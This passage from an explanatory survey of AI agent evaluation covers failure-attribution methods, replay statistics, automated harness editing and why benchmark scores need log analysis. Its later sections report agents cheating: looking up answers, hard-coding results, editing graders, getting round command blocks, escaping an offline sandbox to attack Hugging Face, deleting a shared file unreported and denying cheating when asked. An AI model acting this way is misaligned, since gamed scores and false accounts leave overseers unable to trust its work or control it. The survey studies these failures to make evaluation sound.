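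Under this definition, calling a step decisive is a claim about a run that did not happen. The trace records only the run in which the model wrote 4471. The claim is that if the model had written 4417, the payment system would have accepted the request, the shop would have paid $65, and nothing would have gone wrong afterwards. That is a safe guess when only one model call remains, but in a run of 150 steps, the agent might have made a different mistake twenty steps later. Models also sample their output at random, so a corrected run would succeed only with some probability.

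What counts as a correction also matters. If `find_orders` had returned only the newest order, a developer could still have made the run succeed by typing 4417 into the second call, but that number would not have been available to the model. The method of Deng and colleagues therefore checks whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point. Here none was, so the fault lies in the tool. A test that accepts only an agent and a step number as its answer has no good way to record a tool fault.

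### Who&When and its three methods

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, consists of 184 failed runs by systems in which several agents divide the work. Human annotators named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports that 126 of the runs come from automatically generated teams of agents and average 8.7 steps, while the other 58 come from hand-built teams and average 51.6.

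The benchmark came with three methods, all of which use a model judge, meaning a language model that labels runs:

- All-at-Once: the judge reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- Step-by-Step: the judge reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it labels as the decisive error.
- Binary Search: the judge picks the half of the log that contains the error, then the half of that half, until one step is left. A log of 128 steps takes seven questions.

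According to *DoVer* (2025), the best models of the time found the exact step in fewer than 10% of cases. Newer models do better. Deng and colleagues reran the three methods in 2026 with several models, including GLM-5.2, and compared them with their own method, DeFA:

| Method, with GLM-5.2 | Responsible agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-Once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
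| Step-by-Step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary Search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

A judge that reads the whole log at once (All-at-Once) is fairly good at identifying the agent at fault but poor at identifying the step. A judge that reads one step at a time (Step-by-Step) is better at identifying the step but worse at identifying the agent, probably because it has to decide before reading what the step led to, and an odd but harmless early step can end the search. Step-by-Step also uses more tokens. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Luo and colleagues measured 111,100 tokens per run, compared with 8,400 for All-at-Once.

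The last column makes the older methods look better than they are. In a short log of nine steps, a developer who always guesses the middle step, without using a model, will be within three steps of seven of the nine possible answers.

Two other collections from 2025 are broader in scope. TRAIL provides traces in which people have located and categorised the errors. MAST is a taxonomy of how teams of agents fail, with 14 failure modes drawn from 150 traces. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) puts the number of traces in MAST at over 1,600. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) summarises MAST's three main groups as problems with the specification, misalignment between agents, and missing or faulty verification.

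A list like this helps a team count what goes wrong. It is weaker evidence of causes, because in MAST's own data verification failures often appear in successful runs too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, use this to argue that a label assigned by reading a finished log can't show whether the labelled problem caused the failure or merely accompanied it.

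### Following the links between steps

DeFA's 52.7% is among the best published results on Who&When. The method first works out which steps depend on which. Some links follow from how the agents are set up, such as those between a tool request and its result, or between an assignment and the agent that carries it out. A language model writes rules for matching these links based on the log's format, and an ordinary program applies the rules to every step. The model then adds links based on meaning, for example where a calculation uses a number from an earlier search. If the log is long, the model reads one segment at a time in full, with summaries of the others so that it can check whether a later step used a suspicious value.

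Next, the model lists the steps that may have violated a requirement of the task. It traces each step back to its sources and forward to its effects, which produces a second graph of how an error could have spread. Finally, it compares the listed steps and chooses the one whose correction would most plausibly have made the run succeed.

Deng and colleagues describe agents that had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12 one agent retrieved a table, at step 16 another compared the rankings, and at step 19 the system answered five, when the correct answer was six. The table listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but the second agent had put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. The graph linked steps 12, 16 and 19, so the judge could compare the table with how the second agent used it, and correctly identified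 step 16 as the one that went wrong.

The links seem to matter, because accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2% when Deng and colleagues kept the same suspects but removed the links of the second graph from the final stage. Long runs are still a serious problem. DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time on runs of 33 to 130 steps, which are the logs developers would least like to read themselves.

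CoLFA needs less computation. It uses fixed rules to work backwards from the final result, following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers, names or quotations that recur in the log. It then sends the judge a shortened log in a single call, using about 7,100 tokens per run. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it found the exact step in 46.7% of the Who&When runs. This score can't be compared directly with DeFA's, because the two tests used different models and setups. For instance, Luo and colleagues gave the judge the correct answer to each task, which a developer often won't have. On LongRCA, a benchmark with runs averaging 156 steps and no answers supplied, CoLFA's best score was 23.6%, and its guesses were off by 35 steps on average.

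A method's score can also depend on who tests it. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) presents another graph method, CHIEF, and reports exact-step scores of 52.0% and 29.3% on the two parts of Who&When. When Luo and colleagues reran CHIEF with their own models, it scored at most 41.3% and 13.8%. They may have adapted the method imperfectly, or the original scores may have depended on a particular model.

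Methods score much higher on *Who&When Pro* (2026), a collection of 12,326 failures that researchers caused deliberately by fault injection. They replayed a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and inserted an error there, so they knew the right label without asking annotators. DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 text runs from this collection. But All-at-Once, with the same model, found it in 69.7%, compared with 17.9% on the original benchmark, so the planted errors are evidently much easier to spot.

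Part of the reason may be that the runs contain clues unrelated to the failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) identifies cues in Who&When Pro that can reveal the faulty step. The position of the labelled step can also make it easy to guess. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a rule that ignored the text and always named the last step was right 96% of the time on one set of retail tasks. For a developer deciding how far to trust an automatic diagnosis, DeFA's 80.3% is a worse guide than its result on the original Who&When, where it was right about half the time, mostly on short runs.

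### Editing a step and running it again

A developer can also test a diagnosis by changing the suspected step and continuing the run from there. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run with an alternative, reruns all the later steps, and uses a checker to establish whether the task now succeeds. It then looks for the smallest change that still works when rerun. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that CausalFlow predicts the later steps when it has no environment in which to rerun them. The result is then another judgment about what would have happened, since the changed run did not take place. DoVer edits a message or plan at a saved point and resumes the run.

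A single successful replay is weak evidence that the corrected step caused the failure. Suppose a developer suspects step 78 of a 156-step run. With the original step left in place, the agent still succeeds in 20% of replays, because its later output varies. With the step corrected, it succeeds in 60%. If the developer replays only the corrected version once and it succeeds, that could easily be luck. Five replays of each version might give one success for the original and three for the corrected version. Even if the correction made no difference, four successes in ten replays would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

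The usual formula for comparing two success rates gives the number of replays needed for each version. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, it is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.2)² ≈ 22.3

or 23 after rounding up. The 0.4 is the average of the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. A smaller effect takes far more replays. If the correction raised success only from 20% to 30%, the developer would need nearly 300 of each.

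The developer in this example therefore needs 46 replays to test one suspect. Each covers the second half of the run, so together they take as many steps as 23 complete runs. The number of tokens grows faster than the number of steps if the harness resends the history with every call. Luo and colleagues used about 53,000 tokens to read an average LongRCA log once. A replay from the middle of such a run would make 78 calls averaging roughly 40,000 tokens, or about 3 million tokens. Forty-six replays would use over 140 million, compared with about 22,000 for a CoLFA diagnosis. Caching would make most of those tokens cheaper, but the difference would still be very large.

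Testing every step of the run in this way would take 7,176 replays. Even if no step mattered, 5% of the 156 tests would come out positive by chance, producing about eight false alarms. It is more sensible to use a reading method that takes little computation to pick out a few suspect steps, then replay only those.

Some runs can't be replayed safely. The shop can't issue a real refund 46 times to find out what went wrong, so it would need a test copy of the payment system containing the same orders. Wang and colleagues found that few studies intervene in a run and execute it again, and they name irreversible actions, outside services and cost as obstacles.

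Even a test copy may not reproduce the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved an agent environment at 24 points and restored it, using a fixed program in place of a model. The simulated tools failed at random, but the saved copies did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when they failed 20% of the time. The final results still matched throughout, so a developer who compared only those would have missed the problem. Saving the position in the random sequence removed the differences.

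Researchers can also use fault injection to study a working system. Seyedghorban and colleagues built a tool that adds delays, dropped messages or malformed answers to a run and marks them in its OpenTelemetry trace. They delayed one model call by a second in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. The runs took 48 seconds longer on average, though the median increase was 14 seconds. A pause doesn't change the text that later agents receive, so some of the increase is probably ordinary variation between runs. In a two-agent demonstration, the same delay added 1.05 seconds.

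### Checking the judges by replay

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used replay to examine the judges. They took 47 failed runs by a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automated tests. They restarted the agent from many points in each run and counted how often it then succeeded. If the agent succeeds in half of its restarts from step 19 and none from step 20, it lost the task at step 20.

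They used an average of 331 continuations per run, even with a schedule that started at widely spaced points and then focused on the largest drops. They could reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs (74%) because the others contained values that changed from one execution to the next.

Four model judges labelled the same failures. In 66% of their labels, the agent's chance of success did not fall at the step they named, and only 7 of the 162 labels were in the interval with the decisive drop. The researchers estimated that restarting the agent at the point indicated by the measurements would raise expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a judge named would lower expected success by 3 to 8 percentage points.

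The judges did poorly, but a flat success rate does not prove that a label was wrong. The method compares a step with what the same agent usually does at that point. Suppose the refund agent always picks the newest order. Its chance of success is zero both before and after it writes 4471, so the method measures no drop, even though correcting the number would have fixed the run. Shen and colleagues avoided the most extreme cases by choosing tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts. An agent can still habitually make a mistake at one step, however, and restarting it will not show what would happen if someone corrected that mistake.

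### When the labellers disagree

Scores on Who&When depend on the human labels being right, and people often disagree about the exact step. *DoVer* reports 14 uncertain cases in a re-annotation of the benchmark's runs on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. Some disagreement comes from the definition itself. If a run contains two separate fatal mistakes, correcting either one leaves the other in place, so strictly no single step is decisive. An annotator who has to choose one step will probably pick the first mistake or the worst one.

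In the study by Shen and colleagues, a human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5, using the same pages and rules, gave the same answer on 15 of 30 failed runs. Three judges from different model families agreed on only 3 of 57 runs. Two of the newest judges also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, which by definition contained no decisive error.

Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when labellers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), an author checked the root-cause labels, and kappa on the exact cause was 0.33 for one group of them. *Verifying the Verifiers*, by contrast, reports 0.929 among people who classified failures on a software benchmark. Its categories include defects in the benchmark task itself, so the annotators were answering a broader question than which of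 fifty steps was decisive. An automatic system that could run code and tests reached 0.833 on the same kind of classification.

Someone repairing an agent may need only a broad answer. *CARE* (2026) describes a process that replays a failure by a customer-service agent in production, changing the model, the instructions and the tools separately. If the failure disappears when only the tool changes, the model doesn't need correcting. If the process can't isolate a cause, it leaves the cause labelled "unknown". This is sensible, because a wrong diagnosis could teach the model to work around a broken tool.

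### From diagnosis to repair

A diagnosis can improve an agent without changing the model's weights. Deng and colleagues tested this with skills, which are written instructions that an agent can consult. An existing system, Trace2Skill, rewrote skills for spreadsheet work after analysing 100 tasks. When the researchers replaced its analysis of failed runs with DeFA's, accuracy on another 100 tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis. DeFA's diagnoses can therefore produce useful advice even though it often misses the exact step that went wrong.

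Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, which appeared in April, go further and let an agent rewrite most of another agent's harness. They started with a deliberately bare harness whose only tool ran shell commands. Seven kinds of component, including the instructions, tools, long-term memory and the code that runs between steps, were stored as separate files, so that each edit could be undone on its own. The model, GPT-5.4, stayed fixed. Each round of the loop went as follows:

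1. The coding agent attempts every task at least twice with the current harness.
2. A program cleans the traces and puts them into a standard form.
3. From the second round on, the loop compares the new results with the predictions attached to the previous round's edits, and undoes edits that did not work.
4. A debugging agent examines the traces, reports on why each task failed or succeeded, and condenses the reports into an overview. The original traces stay available for checking.
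5. An editing agent reads this material and changes the harness. For each edit it records the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break.
6. The loop saves the new version, keeps track of the best-scoring harness so far and starts again.

The editing agent could not change the traces, the model's settings or the program that checked the results. Otherwise it could have raised the score by disabling the checker or giving the model more time to reason.

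Lin and colleagues ran ten rounds on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent completes through a command line. This took about 32 hours and at least 1,780 attempts. The success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, a gain of six or seven tasks. Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, scored 71.9% overall but did better on the 30 hardest tasks, by 56.7% to 53.3%. The gain comes from a single campaign, and the researchers chose the best round using the same 89 tasks on which they report the score, which tends to favour a lucky round.

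The editing agent recorded which tasks it expected its changes to fix, and about 34% of those tasks did improve, against 6.5% for random guesses. It was much worse at predicting harm, naming only 11% of the tasks that got worse. Some of those declines may have been chance. If an agent passes a task half the time and tries it twice per round, it will score lower in the next round 31% of the time even if the harness hasn't changed. Two attempts per task are enough to estimate an average over 89 tasks, but they are weak evidence about any single task.

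Lin and colleagues added the new components to the original harness one at a time to find out which edits mattered. Long-term memory alone raised the score to 75.3%, the tools alone to 73.0%, and the code between steps to 71.9%. The rewritten instructions alone lowered it to 67.4%. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, more than the 7.3 points gained with the complete harness. The researchers attribute this to overlap between the components, several of which made the agent recheck its finished work and used up its steps.

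They also tested the new harness on other models without further edits. On Terminal-Bench 2, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 51.7% to 61.8%, Qwen-3.6-Plus's from 56.2% to 62.5%, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's from 36.5% to 41.6%. GPT-5.4 gained 2.3 points at both a lower and a higher reasoning setting. The gains were therefore not limited to one model, but these tests used the same 89 tasks as the editing, so the harness may still have been tailored to those tasks.

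The test on SWE-bench Verified used new tasks, and the gain nearly disappeared. The edited harness solved 75.6% of the 500 problems, two more problems than the original harness (75.2%), and used 12% fewer tokens. Two other automatic methods, which had learned from Terminal-Bench 2 without changing the tools or the code between steps, solved slightly fewer problems than the original harness and used 11% and 29% more tokens.

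## Checking what a benchmark score means: the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The 77.0% that Lin and colleagues reached on Terminal-Bench 2 is a typical benchmark score. A program checked what the agent left at the end of each attempt, and the score is the share of attempts that passed. Other benchmarks run unit tests on the agent's code, compare its answer with a stored correct one, or have a model judge the answer. Nearly all of them reduce a run of perhaps hundreds of steps to a pass or a fail.

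Suppose a benchmark includes the refund request from the first section, and its grader checks the payment system for a $65 refund on order 4417. An agent that compares the order dates with the customer's message passes, but so does an agent that always refunds the first order on the list, if the October order happens to come first. Agents that fail can also behave very differently from each other. One that refunds nothing and asks a member of staff for help gets the same zero as one that refunds every order the customer ever placed.

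### Nine benchmarks and 21,730 runs

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried to make agents' benchmark scores comparable and to find out what produced them. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000 in total, or less than two dollars per run.

| Field | Benchmarks | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | Online Mind2Web, AssistantBench, GAIA | Find a product using a shop's filters |
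| Science | CORE-Bench Hard, ScienceAgentBench, SciCode | Reproduce a paper's results from its code |
| Programming | SWE-bench Verified Mini, USACO | Fix a reported fault in real software |
| Customer service | TAU-bench Airline | Handle a simulated customer's flight booking |

The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek's R1. Newer models have overtaken all of them since the study appeared in October 2025, so its rankings are mostly of historical interest, but the kinds of fault it found are still a problem.

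The researchers wrote software that could run any agent on any of the benchmarks, as long as the agent's developer provided one standard function for passing it a task. It could run each task on its own virtual machine, with hundreds of machines running at once, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. The software also recorded every model call, and the researchers published all the logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens.

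They often ran the same model in more than one harness, and the choice of harness mattered a great deal. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 in a harness called Browser-Use cost $1,577, while GPT-5 in another, SeeAct, cost $171, and their accuracy differed by no more than two percentage points. A higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Because repeating the runs would have cost too much, most of these results come from a single attempt at each task, and some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance.

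Some failures came from the infrastructure rather than the model. If a provider rejected a call because of rate limits and the harness neither retried nor reported the error, the benchmark recorded a wrong answer. The provider Together AI also replaced the version of DeepSeek R1 at one of its addresses without changing the name, so evaluations before and after the switch tested different models.

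### What the logs contained

Kapoor and colleagues used a tool called Docent to analyse the logs from four of the nine benchmarks. A researcher describes a type of behaviour in a rubric, and Docent uses language models to search the logs for examples. The main analysis covered 1,634 logs from AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench, with rubrics for failures to follow instructions, failed tool calls, self-correction, checking results, obstacles in the environment, and shortcuts. The researchers examined the fourth benchmark, TAU-bench, separately.

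The study reports eight cases under AssistantBench, which has 33 tasks, in which an agent found the benchmark's answer online, either in a paper or on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The analysis covers 36 combinations of model and harness, probably about 12 for each benchmark. That would make roughly 400 AssistantBench runs, about 2% of which contained a looked-up answer. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests, instead of calculating them.

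Other agents did things that would have harmed a real customer, such as paying for a flight with the wrong credit card. Kapoor and colleagues write that agents "often" took actions with potentially catastrophic effects. The benchmark's score doesn't reflect this, because an agent that leaks a customer's card details while failing a task gets the same score as one that declines to answer.

TAU-bench's official repository included an agent whose instructions contained worked examples, a common way to show a model what to do. Some of the examples came from the benchmark itself, so the agent had access to material from the test it was taking. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the evaluations, and removed that agent's results. Anyone who had used the same agent without reading the logs could have published an inflated score without knowing it.

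Scores can also be too low. Agents on AssistantBench are told not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even though it had found the right information. When an agent couldn't complete a task, the benchmark also required a blank answer, but the harness required an answer with a separate field set to "false". Some models then explained why they were abstaining, and the grader marked the explanation as a wrong answer.

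In roughly 40% of failed tasks, agents ran into at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. On AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the final answer broke an explicit instruction in over 60% of failures. Agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. That doesn't show that checking caused the success, since easy tasks may also be easier to check.

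A language model produces Docent's flags, so the researchers read a sample of the flagged logs to estimate Docent's precision, the share of flags that are correct. This is a sensible check, but it doesn't measure how many cases Docent missed. To estimate that, someone would have to read logs that Docent had not flagged, and a lot of them if the behaviour is rare. If Docent had missed another eight looked-up answers among the remaining AssistantBench runs, a person who read 50 of those logs at random would find none of the eight about a third of the time.

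### If nine passes came from looked-up answers

Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, and its logs show that it found the answers to nine of those 60 online. What would it have scored if it couldn't have looked them up?

Without looking up the answers, the agent would have scored between 51, if it failed all nine tasks, and 60, if it solved them all. The logs can't narrow this range, because they contain only the runs in which the agent looked up the answer. As with the decisive error in a failed run, the question is about something that didn't happen. Even if a log shows that the agent had made good progress before it searched, it could still have made a mistake later.

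Leaving out the nine tasks would give an accurate score only if they were about as hard as the rest. The agent passed 51 of the other 91, or 56%. If agents tend to search for answers when they get stuck, the nine were harder, and 56% is too high.

A better solution is to rerun the nine tasks without access to the answers. If the agent now solves four, the estimate becomes 55. Repeating each task a few times would make the estimate steadier. Until someone does this, a rival that passed 56 tasks without looking up answers could be better or worse than this agent. The range also depends on the nine flags being right and complete, so a missed lookup among the other 51 passes would lower its bottom end.

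The range is much wider in some recent tests. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a test of 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, under three sets of instructions, and an audit of all 1,518 logs. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching for published solutions or reading the files where the test system stored its answers. Without the cheated passes, the pass rate was 26.1%.

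Kouremetis calls 26.1% the solve rate, but it corresponds to the 51 in the example above. It is the lowest score consistent with the logs, because some models that cheated on a task could have solved it without cheating. Earlier audits found much less cheating. The US standards agency found it in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. These figures have different denominators and probably involve different models, so we can't tell from them how fast cheating has grown.

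### The argument that benchmarks need logs

Several of the same researchers later turned these findings into a general argument in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from the observation that people use benchmark scores to decide whether to release, fund or deploy an agent. In doing so, they assume that the score reflects what the agent can do, that the agent can do the same in real use, and that it will do so safely. A list of passes and fails can't confirm any of these assumptions.

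The evidence comes from hundreds of logs and from the reports of organisations that test models. Contrary to the first assumption, agents have copied a fix from a project's history and altered the code that graded them. Errors that lower scores can be just as large. A scoring bug in one benchmark understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 16%, and overly strict tolerances in CORE-Bench understated Claude Opus 4.5's by 17%.

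A study of how useful SWE-bench solutions are in practice found that the software's maintainers would not have accepted half of those that passed. The examples of unsafe behaviour include agents refunding or charging customers more than double the correct amount.

Kirgis and colleagues also analysed TAU-bench Airline themselves, using pass^5, which counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. This is a reasonable standard for customer service, where an agent that usually gets refunds right still leaves some customers without money they are owed. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had understated frontier agents' performance on this measure by nearly 50%.

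A modest number of faulty tests can have an effect of that size. In TAU-bench, another model plays the customer, and it can give the agent wrong information. If this spoiled one attempt in ten at random, even a perfect agent would pass all five attempts only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. The agent would look unreliable, and a developer might spend weeks trying to fix it before reading the conversations and seeing that the customer had given it wrong information.

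Asking an agent how it got its answer isn't a dependable substitute for reading its log, though it would take less work. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a test by the UK AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked.

### Would better benchmarks be enough?

A sceptic could reply that these are faults in the benchmarks, which researchers should fix. For example, they could cut off internet access so that agents can't find the answers online, and keep the tests on another machine so that agents can't edit them. On this view, a well-designed benchmark would give a trustworthy score without anyone having to read millions of tokens.

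Kirgis and colleagues answer that designers can't foresee every exploit, and that more capable agents will probably find more inventive ones. A good deal of recent evidence supports this. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that used other commands to get around a block Qwen's developers had placed on certain GitHub actions. On the web-search benchmark BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the encoded answers online and decoded them.

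Cutting off the internet doesn't always work either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face. Instructions not to cheat had a limited effect in the tests that Kouremetis describes. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system.

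Another approach is to plant a way to cheat in each task and have a program detect whether the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adapted a set of command-line tasks in this way. The designer might, for instance, leave an answer file within reach and record whether the agent opens it. This method doesn't need a model judge, which removes one source of error. However, it covers only the planted exploits, so an agent that cheats in some other way could still pass undetected.

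Hidden tests, which the agent can't see, are a more familiar safeguard. In *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), agents worked on programming problems in an environment where they could easily write the expected answers into their code or edit the test files. The researchers compared hidden tests with a model judge and a program that detected changes to the test files. They checked all three methods against human review. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

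Better benchmarks are still worth having. If moving the grader to another machine would stop agents from editing it, that is better than using a judge to look for the edits. But designers usually learn about a new exploit from the log of an agent that has just used it, so the benchmark and the log analysis improve together.

### Can a model judge be trusted to find cheating?

The harder objection is that log analysis reintroduces the problem it is meant to solve. A benchmark score may be wrong because its grader misses something, but a model judge that reads the logs can miss things too, and its mistakes are less predictable than a unit test's.

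Results on Meta's HackBench make this a serious worry. According to *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), the benchmark contains 169 logs from agents doing machine learning research. The cheating occurred naturally in 41 of them, and researchers inserted it in the other 128. A log averages 264 commands, and the judge has to identify the cheat, which is typically a single command.

The best model, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 64.88. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of cheating commands that the judge found, so a judge with 65% on both would score 65. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 61.47, and the six other models scored below 53. Some flagged many innocent commands, while others flagged few commands and missed much of the cheating.

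This is a harder test than a benchmark's organisers usually need. To correct a score, they only have to know whether a run involved cheating, and a judge could get that right while identifying the wrong command. But a person who wants to check a flag needs to know where to look, or they might have to read a million characters.

Kirgis and colleagues accept that the methods are imperfect, but reply that logs contain information that outcomes can't provide, and that analysing them costs much less than running more evaluations. They also argue that the standard of proof should depend on the purpose. An evaluator who wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database needs only a few real examples, which people can easily confirm. The search should therefore flag anything that might be an example, even if most of its flags turn out to be wrong.

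That reply is convincing for individual incidents but less so for rates, because each missed case or false flag changes the rate, and a judge might be better at catching cases from one company's model than from another's. Researchers can partly correct a rate for a judge's errors if people have labelled a sample of the same logs, including some the judge didn't flag.

The authors also have some interest in the answer. Two of the eleven work at Transluce, the non-profit that makes Docent, and three have posts at the UK AI Security Institute, which maintains software for running evaluations and viewing logs. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue as donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% as donations from those of OpenAI employees, but nothing from the companies themselves. These interests don't make the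 argument wrong, and other people can check many of its examples in the published logs.

### What more tasks can't fix

People who distrust a benchmark score often ask for more tasks, which reduces sampling error but not other kinds of uncertainty. If an agent passes half of the 50 tasks in TAU-bench Airline, its score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. With 500 tasks, the margin would fall to about 4.

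Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, separated the different kinds using 29,923 runs from the leaderboard, which had grown to 54 models and 13 harnesses by the time of their October study. (They count the same model at two reasoning settings as two models.) For one benchmark, they calculate how reliably it ranks models as

reliability = M ÷ (M + T/t + H/h + R/(t × h))

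where t is the number of tasks and h the number of harnesses. M measures how much models differ in general. T measures how far a model's relative performance changes from task to task, H how far it changes from harness to harness, and R is the remaining variation. A result of 1 would mean that the ranking reflects only general differences between models.

Suppose M = 1, T = 2, H = 1 and R = 3.3, with 50 tasks and two harnesses. The reliability is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.04 + 0.5 + 0.033), or 0.64. With infinitely many tasks, both terms that contain t disappear, but H/h remains, so the reliability rises only to 0.67. Testing the models on 50 tasks in four harnesses instead of two raises it to 0.77.

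The real data follow the same pattern. Reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 depending on the benchmark, and adding similar tasks, even infinitely many, would raise it by at most 0.097. Reliability for ranking complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular harness, was between 0.935 and 0.994. A company that plans to deploy exactly the system on the leaderboard can therefore trust the ranking much more than one that wants to put the top-ranked model into its own harness.

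Spreading the same number of tasks over several benchmarks gives a more reliable ranking of models over a broad range of work. In the researchers' projections, using nine benchmarks instead of one raised reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

These calculations use only passes and fails, so they can't distinguish a model that solves tasks from one that finds ways around them. If a model looked up answers on every benchmark and harness, its advantage would count towards M, as a general difference between models. The ranking would be highly reliable, but it would partly reflect how often each model cheats. Adding harnesses and benchmarks wouldn't remove that advantage, but someone reading the logs could see the model looking up answers.

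### Gray Swan's cheating rates

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 current models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

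| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. The four models whose weights anyone can download scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Models from one company can have widely different scores, as Google's do, so a developer's name is a poor guide to a model's score.

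Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A grader that only measured free space would have given it the maximum score.

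The differences at the top of the table are less certain than they look. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches the rates for GPT-6.2 Sol at one end and Gemini 4 Neon at the other, and those rates are uncertain too. The average also doesn't show which scenarios the cheating occurred in. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated once in every 25 runs of each scenario. This matters to a buyer because the first model might be safe for any work that doesn't resemble the scenario it cheated in. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which should help buyers tell the two apart.

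Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. This protects against the kind of leak that spoiled the TAU-bench evaluation, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a scenario was fair or its instructions were clear. The company pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, some of whom presumably care about their place in the table.

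The rates also depend on how many chances to cheat the scenarios offer. MIRI cites a report by the evaluation group METR in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one programming benchmark. Kouremetis describes a rate of 33.0% across 22 models on hacking exercises. The 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 therefore can't be subtracted from that model's score on another benchmark, and whoever runs that benchmark has to read its logs to find out how often the model cheated.

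## Measuring success without an answer key: customer-service agents paid per resolution

The designers of a benchmark write the tasks, so they know the right result before an agent starts. A shop that uses an agent to work out replies to its customers doesn't have the right answers in advance, so it has to infer success from the record: what the customer wrote, what the agent replied, which tools ran, and whether anyone complained afterwards.

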